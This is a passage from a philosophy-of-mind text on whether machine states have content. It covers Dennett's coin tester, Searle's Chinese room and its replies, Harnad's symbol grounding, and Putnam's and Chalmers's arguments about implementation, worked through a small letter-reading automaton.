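The device's insides are the same in both countries. Dennett considers giving it a counter that has already recorded more than a million coins. He thinks this history would not make accepting its first quarter-balboa a mistake if the company chose it to detect quarter-balboas. If the device had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there would mean nothing, though later ones could mean something once people began to rely on the device.

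Suppose someone also takes the CAT machine, which reads printed capitals, to Moscow to check Russian words. The Russian letters С, О and В look just like the Latin C, O and B, although the Russian В sounds like a V. Together they spell a form of the Russian word for "owl". When the machine has read the first two letters, does it expect a Latin B or a Russian В? Its table hasn't changed, and the same shape would lead it to accept. Any difference must come from the people who now use the machine.

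### Whether people are any different

Many philosophers, including Searle, would accept all this about coin testers and insist that people are different. Dennett replies with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The states of an artefact get their content from what its makers or users want it for.
2. This remains true however sophisticated the artefact is. Imagine someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her. It finds energy, makes plans, forms alliances with other robots, and may adopt goals that she would have rejected. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot.
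3. Natural selection designed human beings in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes.
4. So human intentionality is derived too.
5. Natural selection left no record of what any state is for. If two interpretations of a state fit equally well, nothing further determines which is right.

One could resist the second step by holding that the robot's states might come to have content of their own as it learns, but the step from 3 to 4 looks weaker. Derived intentionality has to come from someone who uses or interprets the thing. Natural selection isn't anyone, and Dennett stresses that it has no foresight and represents nothing. It may explain how human thoughts came to be about things, but causing a thing to have a property is different from lending it that property, just as a loaf's warmth is its own even though a baker caused it.

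Dennett saw the difficulty and asked how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answered that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which responds to reasons without representing them. This stretches "intentionality" far beyond its usual meaning. A critic can accept everything he says about evolution and still deny that human thoughts derive their content from it.

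The fifth step doesn't depend on the word "derived", and it is harder to answer. Dennett adapts an example from Putnam about a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have met is methane. Visitors show them some acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means gaseous hydrocarbon. Nothing they have said or done favours either meaning, and Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which is correct.

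The most natural reply is that each of us knows directly what we mean. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein, develops the thought that it would be bizarre if I had only indirect evidence that I mean plus by "plus". This is persuasive for "plus" but much less so for "glug", because the tribe that uses the word has never thought about the difference between methane and acetylene. It does not help at all with the woman on the stairs, who wasn't thinking about what she expected.

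Another reply is that if Anna had beliefs only because an observer ascribed them to her, the observer would need beliefs too, and so would need another observer, and so on without end. Dennett can avoid this regress by saying that Anna has beliefs if ascribing them *would* predict what she does, whether or not anyone tries. But then her beliefs don't depend on any actual observer, which is much closer to his opponents' view.

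Bennett replies that a vending machine was the wrong place to begin. He objects that neither Dennett's machine nor Block's does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it what it wants. He also denies that we need to appeal to evolution to work out what an animal thinks and wants. Suppose that a freak mutation gave an animal many ways of pursuing a goal that its parents lacked, and that it could learn from its successes and failures. Selection would not have given it that goal, but we could still predict and explain its behaviour by saying what it wanted.

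This suggests that meaning can be indeterminate to different degrees. The two-bitser responds to any disc with the right physical properties, and it has no other way to find out what has dropped into it. The tribe can see, smell and burn things, ask questions, and change their minds. Their word "glug" may be indeterminate between methane and a wider class of gases, but it doesn't mean "horse". If they learn some chemistry, they will probably settle on one meaning or the other. The CAT machine can't do anything similar. In Moscow, it has no further test that could distinguish a Latin B from a Russian В, and it would behave the same whichever one it expected.

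## The objection that formal states mean nothing by themselves

A machine with more tests than the CAT machine might tell the two alphabets apart, but John Searle's objection would still apply to it. He argues that no program can give a machine's states content, because a program only specifies how to handle symbols by their shape. If he is right, no number of added states, components or stored tables would make Nelson's machines expect anything.

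### Searle's argument

Searle set the argument out in steps in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a version that runs roughly as follows, with "syntax" as the technical word for form and "semantics" for content:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor suffices for it.
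4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The first premise means that a computer's rules identify symbols only by their shape. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) gives the example of a Turing machine rule: print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule doesn't specify what the 0 or the 1 stands for, and the programmer or user can let them stand for anything. The CAT machine's table is formal in the same way. The second premise is that people's thoughts are about things. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, the words that go through his mind are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

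The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Searle gives different accounts of why it is true. In the 1990 article he writes that a thought experiment demonstrated it, but also that it is true by definition "at one level". In an address, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he calls it a "simple logical truth". If the premise is true by definition, it needs no thought experiment, but an opponent can then ask whether a running computer is an example of form by itself.

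David Chalmers answered this objection with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Recipes are purely formal, form isn't enough to make something crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse the recipe on paper with the baking. Similarly, a program on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical system whose parts affect one another.

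This is slightly unfair to Searle. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and using sand instead of flour won't make a cake, whereas a program doesn't specify what it must run on. According to Searle, a program could in principle run on old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. So if running the right program always produced content, the content would have to come from a pattern of causes that beer cans and brains can share. Functionalists believe content does come from such a pattern, and Searle thinks this is absurd. The four steps don't show who is right.

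Searle concludes only that no program is enough by itself to make a machine think. He calls the opposite view "strong AI". He still thinks that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine from silicon.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, first supported the third premise by asking what it would be like to do a computer's work. He had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether the man ate the hamburger will presumably say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants.

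Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and which symbols to hand back. He can follow them because they identify each symbol only by its shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and someone outside would find both sets of answers equally good, although he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

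Searle has everything the program could give a computer, so he concludes that a computer running it doesn't understand the stories either, whatever language they are in. He admits that understanding comes in degrees, and that he only partly understands German, but he says the computer understands nothing.

### The systems reply

Many critics reply to Searle that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room doesn't. The system includes the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he uses for calculations. This reply suits Nelson, who ascribes an expectation to a whole acceptor rather than to one of its parts.

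Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the stored symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

The last step is doubtful. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland points out that something inside a person can do what the person can't. Parts of our brains solve tensor equations to help us catch cricket balls, but most of us couldn't solve one ourselves. Block and David Cole compare the man who has memorised everything to someone with multiple personalities.

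Cole also imagines the people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The program and its stored information would determine the replies, so they would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the Chinese, then, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance isn't evidence that nobody does. John Haugeland similarly objects that the theory Searle attacks implies that carrying out the program would produce another mind, but not that whoever carries it out would share that mind's knowledge.

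Searle considered the idea that one man might contain two subsystems. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle comes after another. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach also has inputs and outputs and can be described as running any number of programs in between, so by the same standard it would understand something too.

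For similar reasons, Searle rejects McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He says psychology starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admits that he gives no argument for this. McCarthy could reply that a theory may correct our ordinary opinions about thermostats.

So the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system understands nothing. But the only reason the critics have given to think it does understand is its answers. Running many processes at once, as Nelson's superautomaton does, doesn't add another reason. In 1990 Searle imagined a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in a brain-like network. He pointed out that a single man working step by step could compute anything they could. Similarly, a single larger table can do the work of all the superautomaton's components.

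### The robot reply

Other critics accept that the program alone isn't enough and propose to put the computer inside a robot with a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. The computer's symbols could then be about hamburgers because of what the robot sees and does.

Searle first remarks that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the claim that thinking is only handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's output reaches him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands back control the robot's legs, but he knows neither of these facts and is still only matching symbols by their shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and simply moves as it does because of its wiring and program.

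In a 1980 reply to Searle, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor agreed that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that one odd kind of link, with a man in the middle, fails to connect symbols with the world, and that other kinds might still work. The philosopher Tim Crane adds that if Searle memorised the rules and then began acting among Chinese people, he would probably work out before long what the symbols meant, though Crane accepts that Searle would then be doing more than manipulating symbols.

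Searle's answer is also weak because it leaves the camera outside his head, although he met the systems reply by imagining the whole system inside his head. To do the camera's work as well, he would have to respond to the light from the hamburger himself, which would mean looking at the hamburger.

### From form to derived intentionality

Searle draws a further conclusion. He writes that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. In other words, it is derived. To get there from the claim that form doesn't suffice for content, he needs another premise:

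1. The form of a computer's symbols doesn't determine what they are about.
2. If the symbols are about anything, then something other than their form makes them so.
3. Only people's use or interpretation could do that.
4. So if the symbols are about anything, their intentionality is derived.

The robot reply challenges the third step, because a link between a symbol and a hamburger isn't an interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a photograph of Alan Turing. Someone may think it shows another man, but it is still a photograph of Turing because of how it was made. What a thing is about can therefore differ from what someone takes it to be about.

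Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, considers the phrase "derived intentionality" ambiguous and distinguishes causal derivation from conceptual dependence. Causal derivation requires only that something, such as an engineer, caused a device to have its states, while conceptual dependence means that a state is about the letter T only in the sense that somebody uses it that way. Searle needs the stronger claim of conceptual dependence, which the fact that an engineer built the device doesn't establish. Horst still sides with the critics of computational theories on the main question, arguing that symbolic representation can't explain why mental states are about things.

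Eric Dietrich accepts that computation involves interpretation but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Computationalism*, Dietrich (1990) explains that to say a system computes a function, we have to interpret its first state as the function's input and its last state as the output. He then argues that if human cognition is computation, people and computers both have intentionality, and intentionality is almost commonplace. This would not persuade Searle, who rejects the premise that human cognition is computation. Dennett would say that people and computers both have only derived intentionality.

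### The CAT machine with new labels

The Chinese room argument doesn't directly challenge the claim that q2 expects a T or an R, because someone who can't read Latin letters could still use the CAT machine's table to see which two shapes lead from q2 to a "yes".

A relabelling does raise a problem about the letters themselves. Replace C, A, T, R, O and B by P, I, N, T, E and A, in that order. CAT becomes PIN, CAR becomes PIT and COB becomes PEA. If r(s) is the new label for the old letter s, the new transition function δ′ is:

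δ′(q, r(s)) = δ(q, s), for every state q and every old letter s

Write r(w) for the result of replacing every letter in a string w. Then it follows that

δ′⋆(q, r(w)) = δ⋆(q, w).

This holds for the empty string, which leaves both machines in the start state. If it holds for a string, it also holds when we add one more letter, because both machines then make the same move from the same state. So the new machine accepts r(w) exactly when the old one accepts w.

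| State | Accepted continuations with the old labels | Accepted continuations with the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | {CAT, CAR, COB} | {PIN, PIT, PEA} |
| q1 | {AT, AR, OB} | {IN, IT, EA} |
| q2 | {T, R} | {N, T} |
| q4 | {B} | {A} |
| q3 | {λ} | {λ} |
| d | ∅ | ∅ |

Every state keeps its place in the pattern, and every winning state is still winning. Taking also carries over, since the new superautomaton fills in PI? with N or T where the old one filled in CA? with T or R. The executive's stored table doesn't help, because we can relabel it in the same way.

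As five-part lists, these are two different automata, because the definition of an automaton includes its alphabet. But the letters only name the columns, which we could number from 1 to 6 instead. A box of relays that matched one list would match the other just as well. There are 165,765,600 ways to label the six columns with different letters of the English alphabet. Exchanging the labels T and R makes no difference, because their columns are identical, so the same pattern fits 82,882,800 different sets of three "words". Most of these sets aren't made up of English words, and nothing in the table distinguishes the ones that are.

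Perhaps the CAT machine is too small. Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, distinguishes trivial symbol systems from nontrivial ones. His trivial example has two symbols, 0 and 1, which mean "Life is like a bagel" and "Life is not like a bagel". We can swap these meanings and everything still makes sense. But if we swapped the meanings of "red" and "green" in English, most of what people say and write about tomatoes and grass would no longer make sense. Harnad thinks such swaps are generally impossible in a nontrivial system, apart from a few special cases that logicians can prove.

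This is a real difference, like the one McCarthy saw between long and short ciphers. But as Harnad notes, English would make sense again if we adjusted the meaning of every other symbol to fit the swap. So a large system rules out changing only a few labels, but not changing all of them together. In the CAT machine, too, calling the first column P and keeping the other labels would give PAT, PAR and POB, which are useless even though PAT and PAR are English words. The relabelling that gives PIN, PIT and PEA changes every column.

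### What the relabelling proves

The state q2 may still have content even though the table doesn't determine what that content is. The table doesn't determine how much a device weighs either, but the device still has a weight. To reach Searle's conclusion that q2 has no content, we would need to show that nothing else about the device could determine its content.

A more modest conclusion is that the table fixes a state's content only up to relabelling. On this view, in q2 the machine expects one of two symbols that it treats alike everywhere, and in q4 it expects a single symbol that differs from both. This description distinguishes the CAT machine from one that accepts three words with no letters in common, but it isn't enough for ordinary expectations. Anna expects the postman, and saying only that she expects someone who fills a certain place in a pattern doesn't identify him.

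The remaining possibility is that content depends partly on what feeds the input. Suppose an engineer builds two identical boxes of relays, each with six input wires. She connects the first box to a scanner that sends a pulse along the first wire when it reads a printed C, along the second when it reads an A, and along the other four for T, R, O and B. She connects the second box to a scanner that uses the six wires, in order, for P, I, N, T, E and A. When both boxes are in q2, a printed R will make the first box accept but not the second, which accepts only an N or a T. Anyone could discover this by showing the boxes some printed cards, without asking what the engineer calls the wires.

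The scanners themselves differ, unlike a single machine before and after someone paints new letters on its keys. The new paint changes what people type and what they say about the machine, but pressing the third key still has the same effect.

For expectations about letters, the third conclusion seems the best. It explains why the table alone isn't enough, and it doesn't require a reader to supply the rest. But it doesn't settle exactly what the first device expects. A printed T, a certain pattern of light and a pulse on the third wire all come before the "yes", and so far there is no reason to choose one over the others. Causal and functional theories of content try to provide such a reason.

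### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Harnad compares a symbol system with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds a string of symbols that she doesn't understand. Looking those up leads only to more symbols, even though the dictionary is complete and orderly. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols can be connected with what they are about without relying on an outside interpreter.

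Harnad proposes grounding symbols in a robot's ability to deal with the world. He distinguishes several versions of Turing's test, in which a machine has to match a person. In the one he calls T2, the machine only has to exchange letters as well as a human pen-pal would, for a lifetime if necessary. In T3, it also has to match everything a person can do with things, such as recognising a cat or a mat in front of it. He argues that if a robot passed T3, nobody could say its symbols were about cats and mats *only* because we interpret them that way, since the robot would deal with cats and mats itself.

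Grounding conflicts with the view that the mind is only a program, because the robot needs sensors that turn light or pressure into signals, and computation alone can't do this. Harnad notes that a simulated plane doesn't fly, and that a simulated robot in a simulated world doesn't move or see. He agrees with Searle that a program could pass as a pen-pal without understanding anything, but he thinks the Chinese room argument doesn't work against T3, the test that requires a robot to act in the world as well as converse.

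The scanner that recognises printed letters is a very small step towards a grounded system. It blocks the relabelling, because nobody can make the first device accept PIN by renaming its wires. However, Harnad's standard, T3, requires a robot to match people in everything they do, with things present and absent, concrete and abstract. A device that sorts six printed shapes falls far short of this. Passing T3 would be enough to show that symbols don't depend on us for their meaning, but Harnad doesn't establish how much less would do. A frog, for example, can't pass T3 but seems not to need an interpreter.

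Passing the robot test does not guarantee a mind. Harnad writes that even a machine that matched a person down to its molecules might not have one. In his view, the test leaves open about as many possibilities as scientists accept in any theory that goes beyond its evidence. So grounding could solve the relabelling problem without settling whether the grounded states are mental.

### Nelson's free and embodied algorithms

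In the second edition of *The Logic of Mind*, Nelson added reflections on "Searle's Chinese Translator" and began to distinguish between free and embodied algorithms. He wrote that this distinction dissolves many questions about whether the mind works like an ordinary computer or like a network, and it also suggests an answer to Searle.

On a natural reading, a free algorithm is a set of rules considered apart from anything that carries them out, like the CAT machine's table on a sheet of paper. An embodied algorithm is a set of rules physically present in something, such as a box of relays or a nervous system. Searle's first premise is plainly true of free algorithms, but Nelson's mechanism was about rules embodied in the nervous system. Nelson could therefore agree that a free algorithm has no content and still deny that anything follows from this about people.

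This works well against someone who slips from the table to the device without noticing. It works less well against the case of the man who has memorised the rules, which are now in his nervous system and make him produce the right symbols, yet he understands no Chinese. Nelson could reply that the man embodies only the ability to follow English instructions, and that he consults the Chinese rules as a cook might consult a recipe she knows by heart. By 1991 Fodor was arguing along similar lines that the man isn't really running the program, because he comes between each symbol and its effect. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it. The line between following the rules and running the program is certainly hard to draw, since with enough practice the man might stop consulting the rules and simply respond.

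Embodiment alone doesn't answer the relabelling argument. The two boxes of relays embody the same algorithm in the same way, but one responds to CAT and the other to PIN. Nelson also held that every input, output and state is identical with some particular physical or biological thing. The box's inputs are therefore pulses, whatever we call them. But a pulse on the third wire is the same kind of thing in both boxes, even though a printed T causes it in one and a printed N in the other.

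Nelson's definition of fulfilment is more useful here, because it mentions an object that causes a pattern at the acceptor's senses. If we count the scanner as part of the acceptor, the two devices no longer embody the same thing, and Nelson can say that they expect different words. But both boxes can be in q2, which is a winning state in both. The difference between expecting a T or an R and expecting an N or a T then lies in the scanners, so the winning state alone no longer explains what the machine expects.

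### Rapaport's syntactic semantics

In *Semantics as Syntax*, William Rapaport (2017) denies that symbols need anything outside a system to have meaning for that system. He holds that suitable operations on the system's stored knowledge are enough for it to understand a language, even if those operations are purely syntactic.

We normally think of meaning as a relation between a symbol and something else. Anna's brain contains no postmen, so when she connects the word "postman" with postmen, her brain connects the state produced by hearing the word with states produced earlier by seeing postmen. This fits Rapaport's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, that understanding consists in links between symbols, such as Chinese words, and concepts that the system also represents syntactically. On related theories, a computer's state might represent a kiwi because it is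 linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored pictures of kiwis.

The Chinese room gives this view some support. In the room, Searle lacks a connection between the Chinese symbol for a hamburger and his own concept of a hamburger. If he had that connection, he would understand the symbol, and the connection would be entirely inside his head.

The obvious reply is that his concept must already be about hamburgers. Harnad's dictionary example supports this reply, though he did not direct it at Rapaport. A Chinese–English dictionary helps a reader who knows English because the English words already have meanings for her. If she knew neither language, the links between them would only give her more symbols. The relabelling makes the reply more exact because it preserves every link within a system. If links alone fix meaning, they can't distinguish the CAT machine from the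 PIN machine. Adding states for "bird" and "flightless" makes the pattern more distinctive, but we can relabel those too.

Rapaport has also compared the Chinese room with the case of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. One could defend Rapaport by saying that Keller understood the word when she connected two sets of sensations, both already in her nervous system. But in another child, fine sand might always have produced the inner states that water produced in Keller. If a teacher spelled the same word while sand ran over this child's hand, she would form the same connection, and we would naturally say that for her the word was about sand.

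A defender of Rapaport could answer that both children understand the word in the same way and that only its referent differs. This is reasonable, but it divides content into two parts. Relations among symbols might then explain how a state presents its object, while something outside those relations determines whether the object is water or sand.

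## Whether it is a fact that a thing is in a machine state

On Nelson's account, a box of relays expects something only if it is in a winning state, which requires it to realise an acceptor's table. If an observer has to decide which table the box realises, then the observer also decides what it expects. John Searle and Hilary Putnam both gave reasons to think the observer does have to decide. Searle argued that people assign computation to physical things rather than discover it in them. Putnam, who had once proposed that mental states are states in a table, offered a proof that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton without input.

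### Searle's wall

In his Chinese room argument, Searle questioned only whether a computer's symbols mean anything and assumed that it really has symbols. In his 1990 address, he says he should not have assumed that. He compares computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and Searle quotes a cognitive scientist who accepted that a computer could be made of trained pigeons.

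If a thing is a computer whenever someone can describe it in 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. Searle's example is the wall behind his back. So many molecules are moving in it that some pattern in their movements has the same form as Wordstar, a word-processing program. Under that description the wall is running Wordstar, and a big enough wall is running any program a brain might run.

Searle thinks that a stricter definition of computation, which might require causal relations among the program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but his argument does not depend on that example. His deeper claim is that having the right pattern is not enough to make something a computation. We might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, he allows that we might find events in a brain with the same pattern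 as a running text editor, but they would be a computation only if some agent interpreted them as one.

This still leaves Nelson some room. For the transitions, his definition requires only that a device's states follow one another as the table specifies, and Searle agrees that we could discover such a pattern. Nelson could keep the pattern in his definition without calling it "computation". But an acceptor also has accepting states, and being an accepting state seems more like being a chair, which depends on how people use or regard the object, than like having a certain shape.

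### Putnam's rock

Putnam published his proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). The proof relies on the simple mapping account, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this account, a physical system realises a machine if there is a mapping f from the system's states to the machine's states that preserves the machine's transitions. This means that if the machine's table leads from m1 to m2, and the system is in a state p1 with f(p1) = m1, then the system goes into a state p2 with f(p2) = m2.

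Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof in detail. It starts with machines that take no input, so that each state has exactly one successor:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide a period of time into intervals, and group everything the object goes through in one interval into a single broad state.
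3. Map each broad state to the state that the machine should be in during that interval. If the machine should be in the same state several times, map several broad states to it.
4. The object then goes through the machine's states in the right order.

Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. Being in A then means being in the first, third, fifth or seventh broad state.

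Between 12:00 and 12:04, a rock goes through four broad states, one per minute, which we can call s1, s2, s3 and s4. The CAT machine takes input, but if we fix the input as CAT, the machine can go through only one sequence of states, and we can map the rock's states to it. We can just as easily map them to the sequence for COB, or for a string the machine rejects, such as TAR.

| Minute starting | Rock's state | Mapped as if reading CAT | Mapped as if reading COB | Mapped as if reading TAR |
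|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| 12:01 | s2 | q1 | q1 | d |
| 12:02 | s3 | q2 | q4 | d |
| 12:03 | s4 | q3 | q3 | d |

At 12:02 the rock is therefore in q2, q4 and d under different mappings. The states q2 and q4 are winning and d is not, so by Nelson's definition the rock both expects something and expects nothing.

Putnam concluded that functionalism could not be right about the mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses his construction against the idea that computational structure is enough for consciousness. If it were enough, and if any object can realise any computation for a limited time, rocks, clouds and rivers could be conscious.

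Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that s1 to s4 are not natural states of a rock, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection.

### What would have happened with an O

Chalmers objects that a table contains a conditional for every combination of state and input, not just for those that occur in one run. A device realises the table only if all of these conditionals are true of it, including those it never uses. For example, the CAT machine's table has thirty-six entries, and a run on CAT uses three of them.

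The rock fails this test, because even the changes it did go through were not reliable. Putnam's proof requires the rock to be open to outside influences, so a slightly different breeze at 12:02 might have put it into a state other than s3.

The more important failure is that the rock would not have followed the table if the letters had been different. Suppose a woman stands next to the rock and says "C", "A" and "T", one letter a minute. If she had said "O" instead of "A", a box of relays would have gone to q4, from which it would accept after a B but not after a T. The sound might have shaken the rock's surface slightly differently, but the rock would not have entered a state from which B leads to q3 and T leads to d. The rock therefore doesn't realise the table, and it was never in q2.

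Several recent replies to Putnam make the same argument. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a system doesn't multiply just because we can map "3 × 3 = 9" onto one thing it did. The mapping has to work repeatedly, and for other inputs too. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), Putnam's argument succeeds only against the view that assigning labels is enough.

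*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies with a measure of intelligence that depends on how many independent outputs a system produces in response to distinct inputs. Relabelling a wall's states afterwards doesn't give it any new outputs, so its score stays near zero. That may be a good reason to deny that walls are intelligent, but the score doesn't determine which state of which machine table a thing is in.

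Some critics reject Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's general conclusion and defends a weaker one about what an object does over a limited time. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin about whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a device could alter or end a conscious experience. The block makes some conditionals about the device false, but it changes nothing that is actually going on in it.

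The puzzle is much less troubling for expecting. Suppose that the box is in q2 and an engineer cuts the wire for R. Nothing else happens at that moment, but an R would no longer lead to acceptance, so the accepted continuations shrink from {T, R} to {T}. This is the right result, because what someone expects depends largely on what would fulfil or disrupt her expectation. Nelson left feelings out of his theory, so he can accept Chalmers's test without solving Maudlin's puzzle.

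### A strip of paper in state q2

Chalmers then shows that his test is easier to pass than it looks. An object passes the test for a machine without input if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He concludes that machines without input are too simple to describe a mind, since nothing can make them take one path rather than another.

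For machines with input, Putnam had claimed only that a system realises every table that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers finds that this is true of any system that has a dial and a memory of all its inputs. The dial covers states that the machine can't reach from its starting point. The CAT machine has no such states, so a memory is enough.

For example, a device might stamp each incoming letter on a strip of paper with room for four letters, and do nothing once the strip is full. The strip can carry 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 different strings, counting the empty one. We can map the blank strip to q0, C to q1, CA to q2, CO to q4, and CAT, CAR and COB to q3. The other 1,548 strings map to d. All thirty-six conditionals are then true. If an O came after the C instead of an A, the strip would read CO, and a B would then make it read COB. The strip passes the test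 that the rock failed, so it really is in q2 after C and A.

But the strip also realises the table of a machine that accepts only BAT. Under that mapping, a strip that reads CA is in the dead state. The strip likewise realises a table for every other set of words with at most three letters, since it records enough to determine the state of any such machine. It is a fact that the strip realises each of these tables. Yet it would be strange to say that a strip of paper expects CAT, expects BAT and so on through all the words it could still spell.

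Nothing on the strip counts as a "yes", so suppose we add a lamp that lights when the strip reads CAT, CAR or COB, and agree that a lit lamp means "yes". The device then realises all and only the tables that accept exactly those words, however differently those tables work inside. Putnam inferred that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism. Chalmers gives the example of a simple machine that always outputs 0 and a complicated one that tests whether numbers are prime but outputs 0 whatever it finds. Once the simple machine has a dial and a memory of its inputs, it realises the complicated machine's table.

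This is a problem for Nelson's explanation of the ambiguous cube, which requires two acceptors to differ in meaning even though they accept the same drawings. It doesn't affect his definition of expecting, because deterministic tables that accept the same words also accept the same continuations.

In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes the general problem he discussed in a 2009 article, which is that a functional description of the usual kind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. The strip illustrates the first possibility without the lamp and the second with it. Godfrey-Smith believes that functionalists can resist such arguments, but only if they revise the popular view that functional descriptions are independent of physical ones.

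Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories which avoid Putnam's result still allow a weaker one. Under the laws of nature, a single system can realise several different complex automata at once. If realising the right automaton is enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this, and says that a powerful computer running two suitable programs would probably have two minds.

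### States with parts

To remedy the memory trick, Chalmers requires states to have parts. Each state of his combinatorial state automaton is a list of substates, and each substate belongs to a separate region of the device. The table specifies how each part changes, given the condition of all the parts. The conditionals now cover combinations that would occur only if someone reset one part and left the others alone.

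A memory could satisfy all these conditionals only if every part recorded the past of every other part. A device with three parts would then triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that his definition still counts these impossible devices as realisations. He suggests that requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition might exclude them, but he doesn't work this out.

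Chalmers's definition doesn't solve the problem for the CAT machine, because the machine's six states have no parts. It does help with the superautomaton, whose component, executive and stored table can occupy different places. An experimenter can change the stored table without touching anything else and observe the effect. The larger table that imitates the superautomaton combines the component, executive and stored table into single states. The definition therefore makes the difference between the two devices a matter of fact, even though they behave alike.

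Setting one part and watching the rest is also the basis of a more recent account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the device and the computation as causal models on which someone can intervene. Their condition is:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), for every permitted intervention i

Here L is the device, H is the computation, τ translates the device's states into the computation's states, and ω translates interventions on the device into interventions on the computation. If we intervene on the device, let it run and translate the result, we should get what the computation gives after the corresponding intervention. For example, if an engineer pushes the relays into the positions for q4 and sends a B, the box should end up in q3.

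This is a demanding test, but its result still depends on which translations we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if we put no limits on the translation. Most researchers avoid this problem by using only linear translations, but the definition does not require them to. The paper finds no principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against its accuracy once nonlinear translations are allowed.

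For the box of relays we can use a very simple translation, since each state corresponds to a few visible switch positions. That seems a good reason to say that the box is in q2 and the rock is not. But then whether a thing is in a state depends partly on how simple the translation is, and Chalmers had hoped to avoid any distinction between natural and unnatural states.

### What makes a state an accepting state

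Even if the transitions are a matter of fact, Nelson's definition also depends on the set F of accepting states. Suppose we keep every transition but swap the accepting and non-accepting states. The machine now accepts in q0, q1, q2, q4 and d, and rejects only in q3.

| State | Accepted continuations before the swap | Accepted continuations after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | CAT, CAR, COB | every string except CAT, CAR, COB |
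| q1 | AT, AR, OB | every string except AT, AR, OB |
| q2 | T, R | every string except T, R |
| q4 | B | every string except B |
| q3 | the empty string | every string except the empty string |
| d | none | every string |

All six states, including d, are now winning. This holds even if we don't count the empty string as a continuation, because every state has at least one letter that leads to d, and d now accepts. After CAB the machine now accepts whatever follows, and after CA a T leads to rejection. The relays in the box still do exactly what they did before.

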